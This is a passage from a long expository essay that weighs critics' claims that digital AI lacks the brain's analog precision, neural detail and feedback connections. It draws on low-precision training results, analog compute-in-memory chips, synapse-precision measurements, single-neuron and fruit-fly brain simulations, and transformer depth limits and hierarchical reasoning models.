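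NVIDIA's 4-bit format is less drastic, but the company has tried it on much larger models. Each number is one of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, and every block of 16 numbers shares a scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained in this format on 10 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 62.58 per cent, compared with 62.62 for an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored slightly higher in mathematics (86.9 to 86.2) and lower in coding (56.7 to 59.5).

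In 2026, NVIDIA used the format to train a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a comparison with 16-bit training that took less compute than training a second model. At three points in training, the developers copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The difference in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged less than 0.4 per cent.

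Those experiments are about training in 4 bits, and NVIDIA tested the finished 12-billion-weight model in 16-bit arithmetic. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers running a model in 4 bits. In one of its comparisons, the score stayed at 52.2 per cent on a set of real programming problems and fell from 76.5 to 75.4 on graduate-level science questions. The largest drop was from 24.4 to 22.1, on tasks in a computer terminal.

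### The fine copy kept for learning

"Trained in 4 bits" is slightly misleading, though. NVIDIA kept about 16 per cent of the main layers of its 12-billion-weight model in 16 bits, because training broke down when all of them used 4. A smaller model, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with even its first and last layers in 4 bits, before a final stage in 16 bits.

All these developers also kept a finer master copy of the weights during training. Training makes a huge number of tiny changes to the weights. If the levels are 0.1 apart and a training step would change a weight by 0.001, rounding to the nearest level cancels the change every time. The master copy lets such changes add up until the coarse weight moves to the next level. Microsoft's model has a master copy in 16 bits, and NVIDIA's has one in 32 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same arrangement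 for a Chinese model that runs with many of its weights in 4 bits.

Learning may need finer gradation than using what has been learned. That would give digital computers the advantage, because a 32-bit number distinguishes far more levels than any noisy voltage. Learning is also possible with coarse weights. With stochastic rounding, for example, a weight that should move by a hundredth of a level instead moves a whole level one time in 100, which has the same effect on average.

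### What coarseness costs

Some results are much less favourable to coarse weights. *TernaryLM* (2026) compares a small model whose weights take only three values with a 32-bit model of the same design, trained on the same data. On new text, the three-valued model had a perplexity of 58.4 and the 32-bit model 28.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The paper presents coarse weights as a protection against memorising the training text. The 32-bit model did memorise far more of that text, but it still predicted new text much better.

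Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a general rule by training 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that low precision acts like a loss of weights. A network with N weights of P bits each performs like a finer network with

N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

weights, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. If γ were 3, for example, a network with 3-bit weights would perform as if it had 63 per cent of them, and one with 6-bit weights as if it had 86 per cent. Rounding the signals between units and the stored context costs about as much again each time, so a network with 3 bits throughout would be down to 0.63³, or 25 per cent. It would need four times as many weights to make up for that.

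Kumar and colleagues estimated that 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of computing power and warned that going below 4 would require disproportionately large models. *QuEST* (2025) lowered the optimum to around 4 bits with a better training method, and trained networks stably with one bit for each weight and each signal. The formula therefore partly reflects how good the methods were. Kumar and colleagues used main models with at most 220 million weights and measured only loss, not performance on tasks. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) adds that such formulas are fitted to data and that no settled theory explains why precision should act like size.

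In the formula, the benefit of extra precision also levels off. With γ at 3 again, 16-bit weights give 99.5 per cent of what perfectly exact ones would, so infinite precision would help about as much as adding one weight to every two hundred. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a different curve, which also levels off. No one can extrapolate such curves to every ability, but the levelling off is the opposite of what the critics should expect, since their argument requires abilities that appear only with very fine gradation and that a larger, coarser network can't match.

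### How finely a synapse is graded

The brain's synapses don't seem to have very finely graded strengths either. In 2015, Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. In some places, one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had always received the same signals, so they should be the same size if synapses set their strength precisely, and they nearly were. From the small differences within these pairs and the wide range of sizes across all the synapses, Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits.

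Later measurements by overlapping groups were similar or lower. In 2018, Cailey Bromer and colleagues found 2.7 bits in another part of the rat hippocampus, and 3.7 bits half an hour after stimulation that strengthens synapses. In 2024, Mohammad Samavat and colleagues used a different method to reanalyse the region Bartol had studied and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

These figures are for a synapse's size, which correlates with its strength but isn't the same thing. Strength also varies from moment to moment, and Bartol's group estimated that setting it as precisely as they had found would take minutes of averaging. Even so, if a lasting connection in the brain holds roughly 3 to 5 bits, the weights of an ordinary 16-bit language model are graded far more finely than synapses, though they are supposed to be coarser.

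### Multiplying with resistors

Analog chips test the other half of the prediction, that graded physical quantities should add something. Running a language model mostly consists of multiplying lists of inputs by tables of weights, and a grid of wires can do this physically. A small device at each crossing of a row and a column represents a weight by its conductance (how easily current flows through it). The inputs are voltages on the rows. The current through each device is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in each column add up by themselves.

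If two rows are at 0.2 and 0.5 volts, a column with conductances of 3 and 1 millionths of a siemens collects 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 millionths of an ampere. A neighbouring column with conductances of 2 and 4 collects 2.4 millionths of an ampere at the same time. A large grid does thousands of these sums at once. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two devices.

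Analog chips are attractive because the weights stay where the computation happens. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) explains that a digital chip can spend more time and energy fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them. But the analog devices that hold the weights never take exactly the conductance an engineer sets, and their conductance drifts afterwards. The converters at the edges of the grid, which turn digital numbers into voltages and turn currents back into digital numbers, also introduce rounding errors.

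In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, measured how such errors affect a language model. They simulated the errors using noise recorded from a 64-core analog chip. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with nearly 4 billion weights, averaged 70.0 per cent on nine tests without noise and 62.0 per cent with it. Its score on school mathematics fell more, from 79.9 to 58.5 per cent.

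They then had the original model write 20 billion tokens of text and trained a copy to imitate it while randomly disturbing the copy's weights, so that the copy learned to tolerate noise. With the chip's noise and 8-bit converters, the copy averaged 66.2 per cent, and 71.4 per cent in mathematics. Its average was about the same, 66.6 per cent, when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits and ran it as a digital model.

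Karfakis and Gupta recovered more of the lost performance without retraining. They simulated a different kind of device, one day after programming, with 6-bit converters at the outputs. The score of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent. Much of the damage came from a few very large weights, which force all the others into a small part of the available range. They therefore mixed the weights before storing them and undid the mixing digitally afterwards. For example, the pair 8 and 0 can be replaced by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which makes both about 5.7. This makes the largest number smaller, and the original pair is easy to get back. With this and a few related changes, Phi-4 scored 72.2 per cent.

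Both papers judge the analog version by how close it comes to the ordinary digital model's score. Neither reports that the analog version gained an ability, partly because these chips are meant to run networks that developers trained on digital machines, so nobody should expect them to do anything new. The results for large language models also come from simulations, and Büchel and colleagues note that real analog chips had only run networks with fewer than 50 million weights. A fairer test of the critics' view would use a large network designed for analog hardware from the start.

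Analog chips are a realistic option for AI only because networks tolerate coarse and noisy weights. If intelligence needed very fine gradation, as the critics suggest, analog devices would be poorly suited to producing it.

### When analog is cheaper

The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar explained in 1998 why analog circuits save energy at low precision and waste it at high precision. An analog circuit can carry an entire number on one wire and add two currents by joining two wires, whereas a digital adder needs many transistors. But Shannon's formula implies that each further bit of precision requires an analog signal four times as powerful relative to the noise, while a digital circuit needs only one more digit.

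Suppose an analog circuit uses 1 unit of energy at 1 bit of precision, and each extra bit quadruples the total, while a digital circuit uses 50 units per bit. At 4 bits, the analog circuit needs 64 units and the digital one 200. At 5 bits they are about even, at 256 and 250. At 8 bits, analog needs 16,384 and digital 400. These figures are invented, and the real crossing point depends on the technology, but whatever the technology, analog uses less energy at low precision and digital uses less at high precision.

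Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design combines many imprecise analog signals, processed side by side, with frequent digital steps that stop noise from building up. He thought the brain probably works this way, with spikes as the digital steps, and that this helps explain why it uses so little power. He estimated the brain's power use at 12 watts, though the usual estimate is about 20. Researchers have found that synapses hold only a few bits each, which is in the range where analog processing should be efficient.

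The same reasoning favors analog AI. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog hardware will have 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of the A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, for models that fit on the hardware. Digital chips also gain from low precision. Ma and colleagues estimate that their three-valued model uses about a twelfth of the energy of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Analog hardware could plausibly close some of the gap with the brain's 20 watts, and it may make AI much cheaper. That supports Chirimuuta's argument about feasible prices more than any argument about what digital machines can't do.

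### Hinton on identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, was interested in analog hardware for its low power, but came to think that digital machines have a more important advantage, which is that what one machine learns can be copied to another. In a 2022 paper, he considered analog devices that learn by exploiting their own physical quirks. No two of these devices are exactly alike, so one device's weights would be useless in any other, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke. He called this *mortal computation*. Brains are mortal in the same way. A teacher can't copy her synapses into a student, so she has to explain things and let the student adjust his own.

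Digital copies of a network have the same weights. A thousand copies can each read different text, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes, so every copy learns from all the text. Developers already train large models this way. Copying Microsoft's small model with three-valued weights transfers about 3 billion bits, whereas Hinton has estimated that an ordinary sentence carries around a hundred. He began warning in 2023 that digital intelligence might therefore be the better kind.

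The analog chips in the previous experiments fall in between. Engineers can put the same weights on every chip, but only approximately, because the noise differs from chip to chip. Büchel and colleagues consider the hardware rather unsuitable for training and expect it to run models trained elsewhere.

Hinton's argument counts against the assumption that any analog feature of the brain must be a strength. Analog processing saves the brain energy, but each person has to start learning from the beginning, and her knowledge is lost when she dies. The argument doesn't show that digital machines will have better judgement than people, because their copies can share bad ideas as easily as good ones.

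### Time and chemistry

Making weights coarser tests only one thing that critics might mean by analog. Neurons also work in continuous time, so a gap of a few milliseconds between two signals can change whether a cell fires. A transformer calculates layer by layer, and the time each step takes doesn't affect the answer. The same is true on a grid of resistors, because converters turn each result back into digital numbers before the next layer.

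Some analog computers do use continuous time. *Reconfigurable Analog Computers* (Ulmann, 2025) describes LUCIDAC, in which eight integrators and four multipliers work at once on changing voltages. People have used it for problems such as Lorenz's chaotic equations, though a digital computer still sets each coefficient as a 12-bit number. LUCIDAC and a larger relative with up to 1,000 integrators are both much too small to run a language model, so they can't show whether a language model would benefit from continuous time.

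These chips also don't imitate the brain's chemistry. Dopamine, for example, can spread through a region and alter how readily its synapses change. The overnight drift of a chip's conductances isn't a substitute for this process. Critics can therefore accept all the results on precision and still argue that timing or chemistry matters, but they would be giving up the simplest version of the claim, that digital numbers are too coarse for thought.

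## A cortical neuron and a fly brain rebuilt in software

Given the results on precision, the critics' remaining arguments are about timing and chemistry, and they depend on how much the details of living nerve cells matter. Researchers have tested this by rebuilding nervous systems in software and seeing what they can leave out. Two of the best-known attempts support different answers. Researchers needed an artificial network several layers deep to imitate a single neuron from a rat's cortex. But a model of nearly the whole fruit fly brain correctly predicts a good deal about how flies feed and groom themselves, even though every neuron in it follows the same simple rule.

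### One rat neuron as a deep network

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies one nonlinearity. In large cortical neurons, inputs arrive along branching fibres called *dendrites*, and currents within a branch can strengthen some combinations of inputs before they reach the cell body. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much more complex these neurons are by finding how large an artificial network must be to predict one's output. Their study is a chapter of Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

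The researchers used a computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, a type that carries signals out of its local circuit. The simulated cell had the shape of a real neuron, and a program calculated its voltages and currents piece by piece by solving thousands of equations. The researchers sent random excitatory and inhibitory spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded more than 200 hours of simulated activity. They then trained networks to predict, from the incoming spikes, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in a given millisecond.

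They first checked the method on a textbook neuron, which only adds up its inputs, slowly leaks the total away and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) could predict its output. Predicting the rat cell's output took a network with five to eight layers. The network that Beniaguev describes most fully had seven layers, each 128 units wide, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

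The network's score for predicting spikes was 0.991. Given one random millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network would assign a higher spike probability to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. A network with this score can still predict many false spikes, because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds. If a cell fires once a second, false alarms in just 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds add two false spikes for every real one. Still, the network did well on inputs unlike those in its training, such as synchronised bursts on one part of the dendrites.

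The simulated cell's excitatory synapses had two types of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA receptors let current in whenever the chemical signal reaches them. NMDA receptors also need the voltage around them to be raised already, so a synapse has more effect when its neighbours are active too. NMDA current lasts for tens of milliseconds. The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors and increased the input so that the cell still fired as often as before. A network with a single hidden layer predicted this modified cell as accurately as the seven-layer network had predicted the original. The seven-layer network therefore needed most of its depth to model how neighbouring synapses strengthen each other's effects.

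A smaller experiment examined this cooperation among nine synapses along one branch of a simulated mouse neuron. A network with four hidden units was enough to predict the branch's effect on the cell body, and one of those units responded most strongly to inputs that arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. After training only on random sequences, the network predicted the branch's response to ordered ones almost perfectly. It had learned the branch's sensitivity to the order of its inputs, which is the kind of timing that critics say digital networks leave out.

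The experiment shows that a cortical neuron, as far as this simulation describes it, does much more than one artificial unit. It could not have detected anything in a neuron that is beyond a digital computer, because the network was copying a simulation that already ran on one. The network also could not learn anything that the simulation left out.

### A smaller network for the same cell

Beniaguev calls the size of his network an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one that works as well. Two years later, *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) reported a far smaller one.

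Spieler and colleagues suspected that the earlier network was large because it had no memory of its own and had to compute its output from the whole recent stretch of input. A neuron carries traces of its past in its voltage and chemistry, so they gave their model a set of memory units whose contents fade at different speeds. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the new inputs with the current memories and computes how to change them. The prediction is a weighted sum of the updated memories.

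This model reached the required accuracy on the same simulated cell, which has 1,278 input channels, with about 53,000 adjustable numbers. The earlier network used about 10 million. A version that first adds up groups of neighbouring synapses, roughly as a dendritic branch does, needed only about 8,000. The "five to eight layers" are therefore the depth that one kind of network needs to imitate the cell, not a count of anything inside it.

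The cell still isn't simple. Accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and the model needed between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than most simplified neuron models have. The design was also useful for other tasks. It was right more than 70 per cent of the time on Pathfinder-X, a test in which a model reads an image as a sequence of about 16,000 points and has to tell whether a line joins two marks. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and many transformers don't learn the task at all. As with the simulated waves in the previous work on oscillating networks, an idea taken from the brain helped on a digital computer.

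### Exclusive-or

A better-known claim about dendrites concerns *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. For example, a staircase light with a switch on each floor can be wired so that it is on when one switch is up and off when both or neither are.

No single unit that fires when its total input exceeds a threshold can compute exclusive-or. The unit must stay silent without input, so its threshold can't be below zero. Each input alone must push the total over the threshold. Both inputs together then push the total even higher, so the unit fires when it should stay silent.

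In 2020, Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported that a human dendrite may be able to compute exclusive-or by itself. In slices of human cortex removed during surgery, they found dendritic spikes that were strongest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and weaker when the stimulus was larger. One active input can therefore produce a strong response, and two together a weak one. In a computer model of such a cell, this was enough to compute exclusive-or.

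Three ordinary artificial units can do it too. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, and let f be the usual nonlinearity, which turns negative sums into zero. The first two units compute

h₁ = f(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = f(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and the third computes f(h₁ − 2h₂). If one input is on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. If both are on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. Gidon's finding is a good reason not to count one neuron as one unit. It doesn't give neurons an ability that networks of simple units lack.

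It is also unclear how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses. The rat cell's response to random input is hard to predict, but a process can be hard to predict without solving a problem, as with the path of a rolling die. Beniaguev suggests testing this by training the artificial stand-in on a useful task, such as recognising handwritten digits, then working out where the synapses would have to go for the biological neuron to do the same. His thesis describes a first attempt with exclusive-or.

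### A fly brain with one rule for every neuron

A *connectome* is a complete wiring map of a nervous system. In 2024, an international group, FlyWire, published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. To make such a map, researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the photographs show which neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine its strength.

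*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates 127,400 neurons in a fly's brain using a map of their connections. Every neuron follows the same rule. A spike in one neuron raises or lowers the voltage of the next in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage drifts back to its resting level of −52 millivolts unless it reaches −45, when the neuron fires and resets. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on the chemical it appears to release, which other software had predicted from photographs of the brain. Shiu and colleagues didn't train the model, and they took all the other settings from earlier research except the strength per synapse, which they had to choose.

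When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Sugar on one side activated the motor neuron on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. The motor neuron's response depended on the actual wiring, as it fired in all 100 runs with the true connection strengths but in 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths.

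Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt, would inhibit feeding. In real flies, these neurons stopped the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

They then tested the model on grooming, which uses a separate circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. In the model, only the first group activated the cell, though one might expect both to from the synapse counts. Recordings from real flies showed the same result. The second group probably fails to activate the cell because it also excites neurons that inhibit it.

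The model got 91 per cent of its 164 predictions right. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because many of the predictions come from a screen of 106 types of neuron in which the correct answer was usually that nothing would happen. The model was right for 101 of the types, but answering "nothing" every time would have been right for 92. Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84 per cent without the screen. A more impressive result from the screen is that, of the 11 types the model predicted would make the proboscis extend, 10 did.

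Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from features of real neurons that it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. Real neurons often fire at a steady background rate, which seems to be why the model was wrong about some inhibitory cells. The model also missed the importance of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that neurons need to make *neuropeptides*, small protein-like molecules that can act beyond a single synapse, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea apparently acts through these molecules, which the wiring map doesn't show.

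### Training a model with the fly's own wiring

The wiring doesn't show how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong its synapses are. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) estimated these properties by training a simulated network. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected like those in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Neurons of the same type shared settings, which reduced more than a million unknown numbers to 734. The researchers then used deep learning methods to adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in film clips.

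They used no recordings of neurons in training, so they could check the result against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the cells known to respond to movement in a particular direction. Many neurons in this part of the fly signal by graded voltages instead of spikes, and the network represents these neurons with the same nonlinearity as the units in the exclusive-or example. The circuit is analog by most definitions, and a digital program predicted much of its behaviour.

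Accurate predictions required both detailed wiring and training. Networks with the right wiring but random settings identified direction-sensitive cells poorly, and trained networks that had only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

Even with both, the 50 versions the researchers trained didn't all work the same way. A cell that prefers upward motion in the real fly also did so in some versions, but it preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in a third group. The groups' average errors on the task differed by only about 1 per cent, so the same wiring diagram can evidently do the same job in more than one way, though the versions with the lowest error tended to match the real fly better.

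### Why the rat and fly results differ

The two lines of research are less contradictory than they seem. The goal of the rat study was to predict one cell's spikes to the millisecond, while Shiu and colleagues mostly wanted to know whether a neuron takes part in a reflex. They say their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. A simple model of a neuron may be good enough to show whether the cell takes part in a reflex but far too crude to predict exactly when it spikes.

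The cells also differ in size. Many neurons in the fly's visual system are so small that the voltage is about the same throughout, so treating each as a single compartment works well. The exception, a cell that spans the entire visual area on one side, needed a separate compartment for each of its many parts. A rat pyramidal cell is larger, with thousands of inputs on its branches, and has more room for separate local computations. So success with simple fly neurons doesn't show that the same rule would work for a mammal's brain.

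The fly map also offers limited evidence about interconnection. Earlier analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly brain, which suggests that signals can spread widely. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that, in a mathematical model of the brain's activity, stimulating one small group of neurons hardly affects those outside it. Dense wiring may therefore matter less for what the fly is doing at any moment than the map suggests, but testing this requires experiments that stimulate neurons across the living brain.

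### What the models leave out

Both models omit *gap junctions*, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Shiu and colleagues also leave out neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger, and Lappalainen and colleagues leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Neither model has a body or learns from experience as a fly does. The connections in Shiu's model never change, and those in Lappalainen's changed only during training.

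Researchers have begun to add the missing body. The first complete brain map left out the nerve cord, which does much of what a spinal cord does, but in 2025 another group mapped the entire brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The same year, Roman Vaxenburg, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a detailed physical simulation of a fly's body. The simulated fly can walk and fly, but artificial networks trained for the purpose control it, rather than a copy of a fly's brain.

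Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulated young zebrafish with seven body segments, two cameras for eyes and a simplified network based on recordings of real fish. Fish hold their position in a current by swimming in the direction their surroundings appear to move, and both the simulated fish and a robot with the same controller could do this by sight alone. The body matters because each swimming movement changes what the eyes see next. But the simulation's water, eyes and muscles were all software, so this loop between movement and sight can work without a physical body.

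### The worm as a warning

A wiring map can still be far from a working copy, as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. It is about a millimetre long and has only about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after about 15 years of work, tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Four decades later, nobody has a program that does everything the worm does.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but its model brain sends signals to the body without getting any back. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, the body also sends signals to the brain. Its 136 model neurons drive 96 muscles, and its senses respond to its changing position as it zigzags towards food. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it still lacks more than half of a real worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behaviour, which includes sleeping,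 searching for food and learning to avoid harmful smells.

One reason is that most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Another is that none of the simulations includes the more than 300 neuropeptides that the worm's genes code for. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the responses of the others to measure how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths predicted from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons were also communicating by chemicals released outside the synapses.

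More data might make up for some of this. Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict roughly two minutes.

A companion essay to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, written by one of the report's leaders, addresses the objection that people who can't build a digital worm have no hope of building anything bigger. It also mentions the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain and fell short of several of its goals. The essay argues that the early projects had far less to work with, which is a fair but incomplete answer. For most of the time since 1986, researchers couldn't record or stimulate the worm's neurons in large numbers, so they couldn't fill the gaps in the map or check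 a model against the animal.

But the fly models still have the same problem as the worm. Their best results come from short, well-studied circuits that rely mainly on fast signals across synapses. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly where slower chemical signals matter, and they cite the worm as evidence.

### Copying a brain is a harder problem than matching it

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word *emulation* for a model that behaves as a brain does for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of detail. Their counterexample is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the author, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the author's brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

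To emulate a human brain, researchers would need the wiring, the behaviour of each type of cell, the strengths of the synapses and how they change, the chemical signals, and some kind of body and surroundings. Nobody knows which of these they could simplify. They would also need recordings to test the result, and no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. In the largest piece of human brain mapped so far, about a cubic millimetre, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts an emulated human brain a few decades away.

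This is good evidence for part of what Chirimuuta says about brains. A full account of what a nervous system does has to include a great deal of biology, and nobody has managed to write one even for a worm. It would be evidence against human-level AI only if copying a brain were the only way to match its abilities, and the fly research gives reasons to doubt that. As Lappalainen and colleagues point out, mathematicians have proved that networks with very different connections can carry out the same computation. That is why they needed the fly's wiring as well as its task. The task alone would have been enough if they had only wanted a network that detects motion, but that network probably wouldn't have detected it the way the fly does.

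A critic can still use the single-neuron studies to argue that human-level AI would take more computing power than some forecasts assume. If it takes thousands of adjustable numbers to imitate one cortical neuron, then estimates that count a neuron as one unit are much too low, and forecasts that use the brain as a benchmark would have to account for that. But the studies copied the cell's whole response to any input, useful or not. An engineer needs to reproduce only the parts that help with the task, and nobody has shown which parts those are.

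## Feedback connections in reasoning and in consciousness

Besides analog processing, the critics point to the brain's feedback connections, which let its interpretation of a scene affect how it processes the next moment's input. A transformer has no such connections, because its signals travel only from the bottom layer to the top.

This lack of feedback might matter for reasoning, consciousness or both. Researchers can test the claim about reasoning by comparing networks with and without feedback loops. The claim about consciousness depends mostly on a disputed theory, whose supporters accept that a computer without the right feedback might do everything a person can.

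### One pass through a transformer

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, to choose each word, whether the problem is "2 + 2" or a difficult proof. A fixed number of layers isn't enough for some problems. Suppose someone lines up five different cups and keeps swapping pairs of them. Working out the final order one swap at a time takes one step per swap, so a long enough sequence takes more steps than the network has layers. The network can save steps by combining many swaps at once, but the number of layers it needs still seems to grow with the length of the sequence.

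William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a precise version of this limit in 2023. If a transformer's numbers have realistically limited precision, one pass through it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits can solve by growing wider, but not deeper, as the input gets longer. Most computer scientists think the cup problem is outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

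A model that writes out its intermediate steps can get past the limit. It writes the order of the cups after one swap, reads that back as part of its input and applies the next swap, and each step needs only a few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for a feasible computation. They found that the model gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

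The written text therefore acts as a feedback connection. While a model works on a later word, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier words, but not what higher layers computed. The model can return a result from the top of the network to the bottom only by writing a word. A word chosen from 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, but that is enough for the proof. This feedback may also be why GPT-6 Astra did so much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when its software preserved its reasoning between moves.

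### A fast loop and a slow loop

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, call written reasoning a crutch. They argue that the brain works through a problem internally, without constantly putting its thoughts into words, and that a network should do the same. Their model (HRM) has only 27 million weights, and its design follows the idea that higher areas of the cortex work slowly and guide faster, lower ones.

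The network has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part computes a new state from the puzzle, its own last state and the slow part's state. It does this several times while the slow part stays fixed. The slow part then uses the result to update once, which gives the fast part a new starting point. After a few such cycles, the network computes an answer from the slow part's state. An outer loop then feeds both states back in and repeats the procedure, up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calculates that a puzzle passes through the equivalent of 384 layers this way, although each part has only four.

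Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, on about 1,000 examples and no ordinary text. One kind came from ARC-AGI-1, an older ARC Prize test. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers rotated, reflected and recoloured each puzzle to create up to 1,000 variants. They reported that their network scored 40.3 per cent on the test, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model of the time.

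Wang and colleagues also compared the trained network with a mouse's brain by estimating how many independent ways the activity in each part could vary. In a network trained on Sudoku, the estimate was about 90 for the slow part and 30 for the fast part, while an untrained copy showed no such difference. In the mouse cortex, the estimate is also larger for higher areas than for lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. They acknowledge that this resemblance is a correlation and doesn't show that the network needs the hierarchy.

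### Replacing the brain-like part

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, reports an independent check in which HRM scored 32 per cent on puzzles that the foundation keeps hidden. That is still impressive for such a small network. The testers then replaced HRM's fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

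The outer loop mattered far more. Going over the answer once more added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. Much of the benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at the test. Practice at refining answers had evidently improved the network's first attempts, which suggests that feedback helps during training as well as while a network works on a problem.

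HRM is also a poor model of how people approach an unfamiliar puzzle. It identifies each ARC puzzle by a label, and can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. That data included the worked examples for the test puzzles, but not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent on the public puzzles, about ten points less than with the full training set.

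Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow part and gave the fast part eight layers instead of four. The network did about as well as the original or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

### Simpler loops

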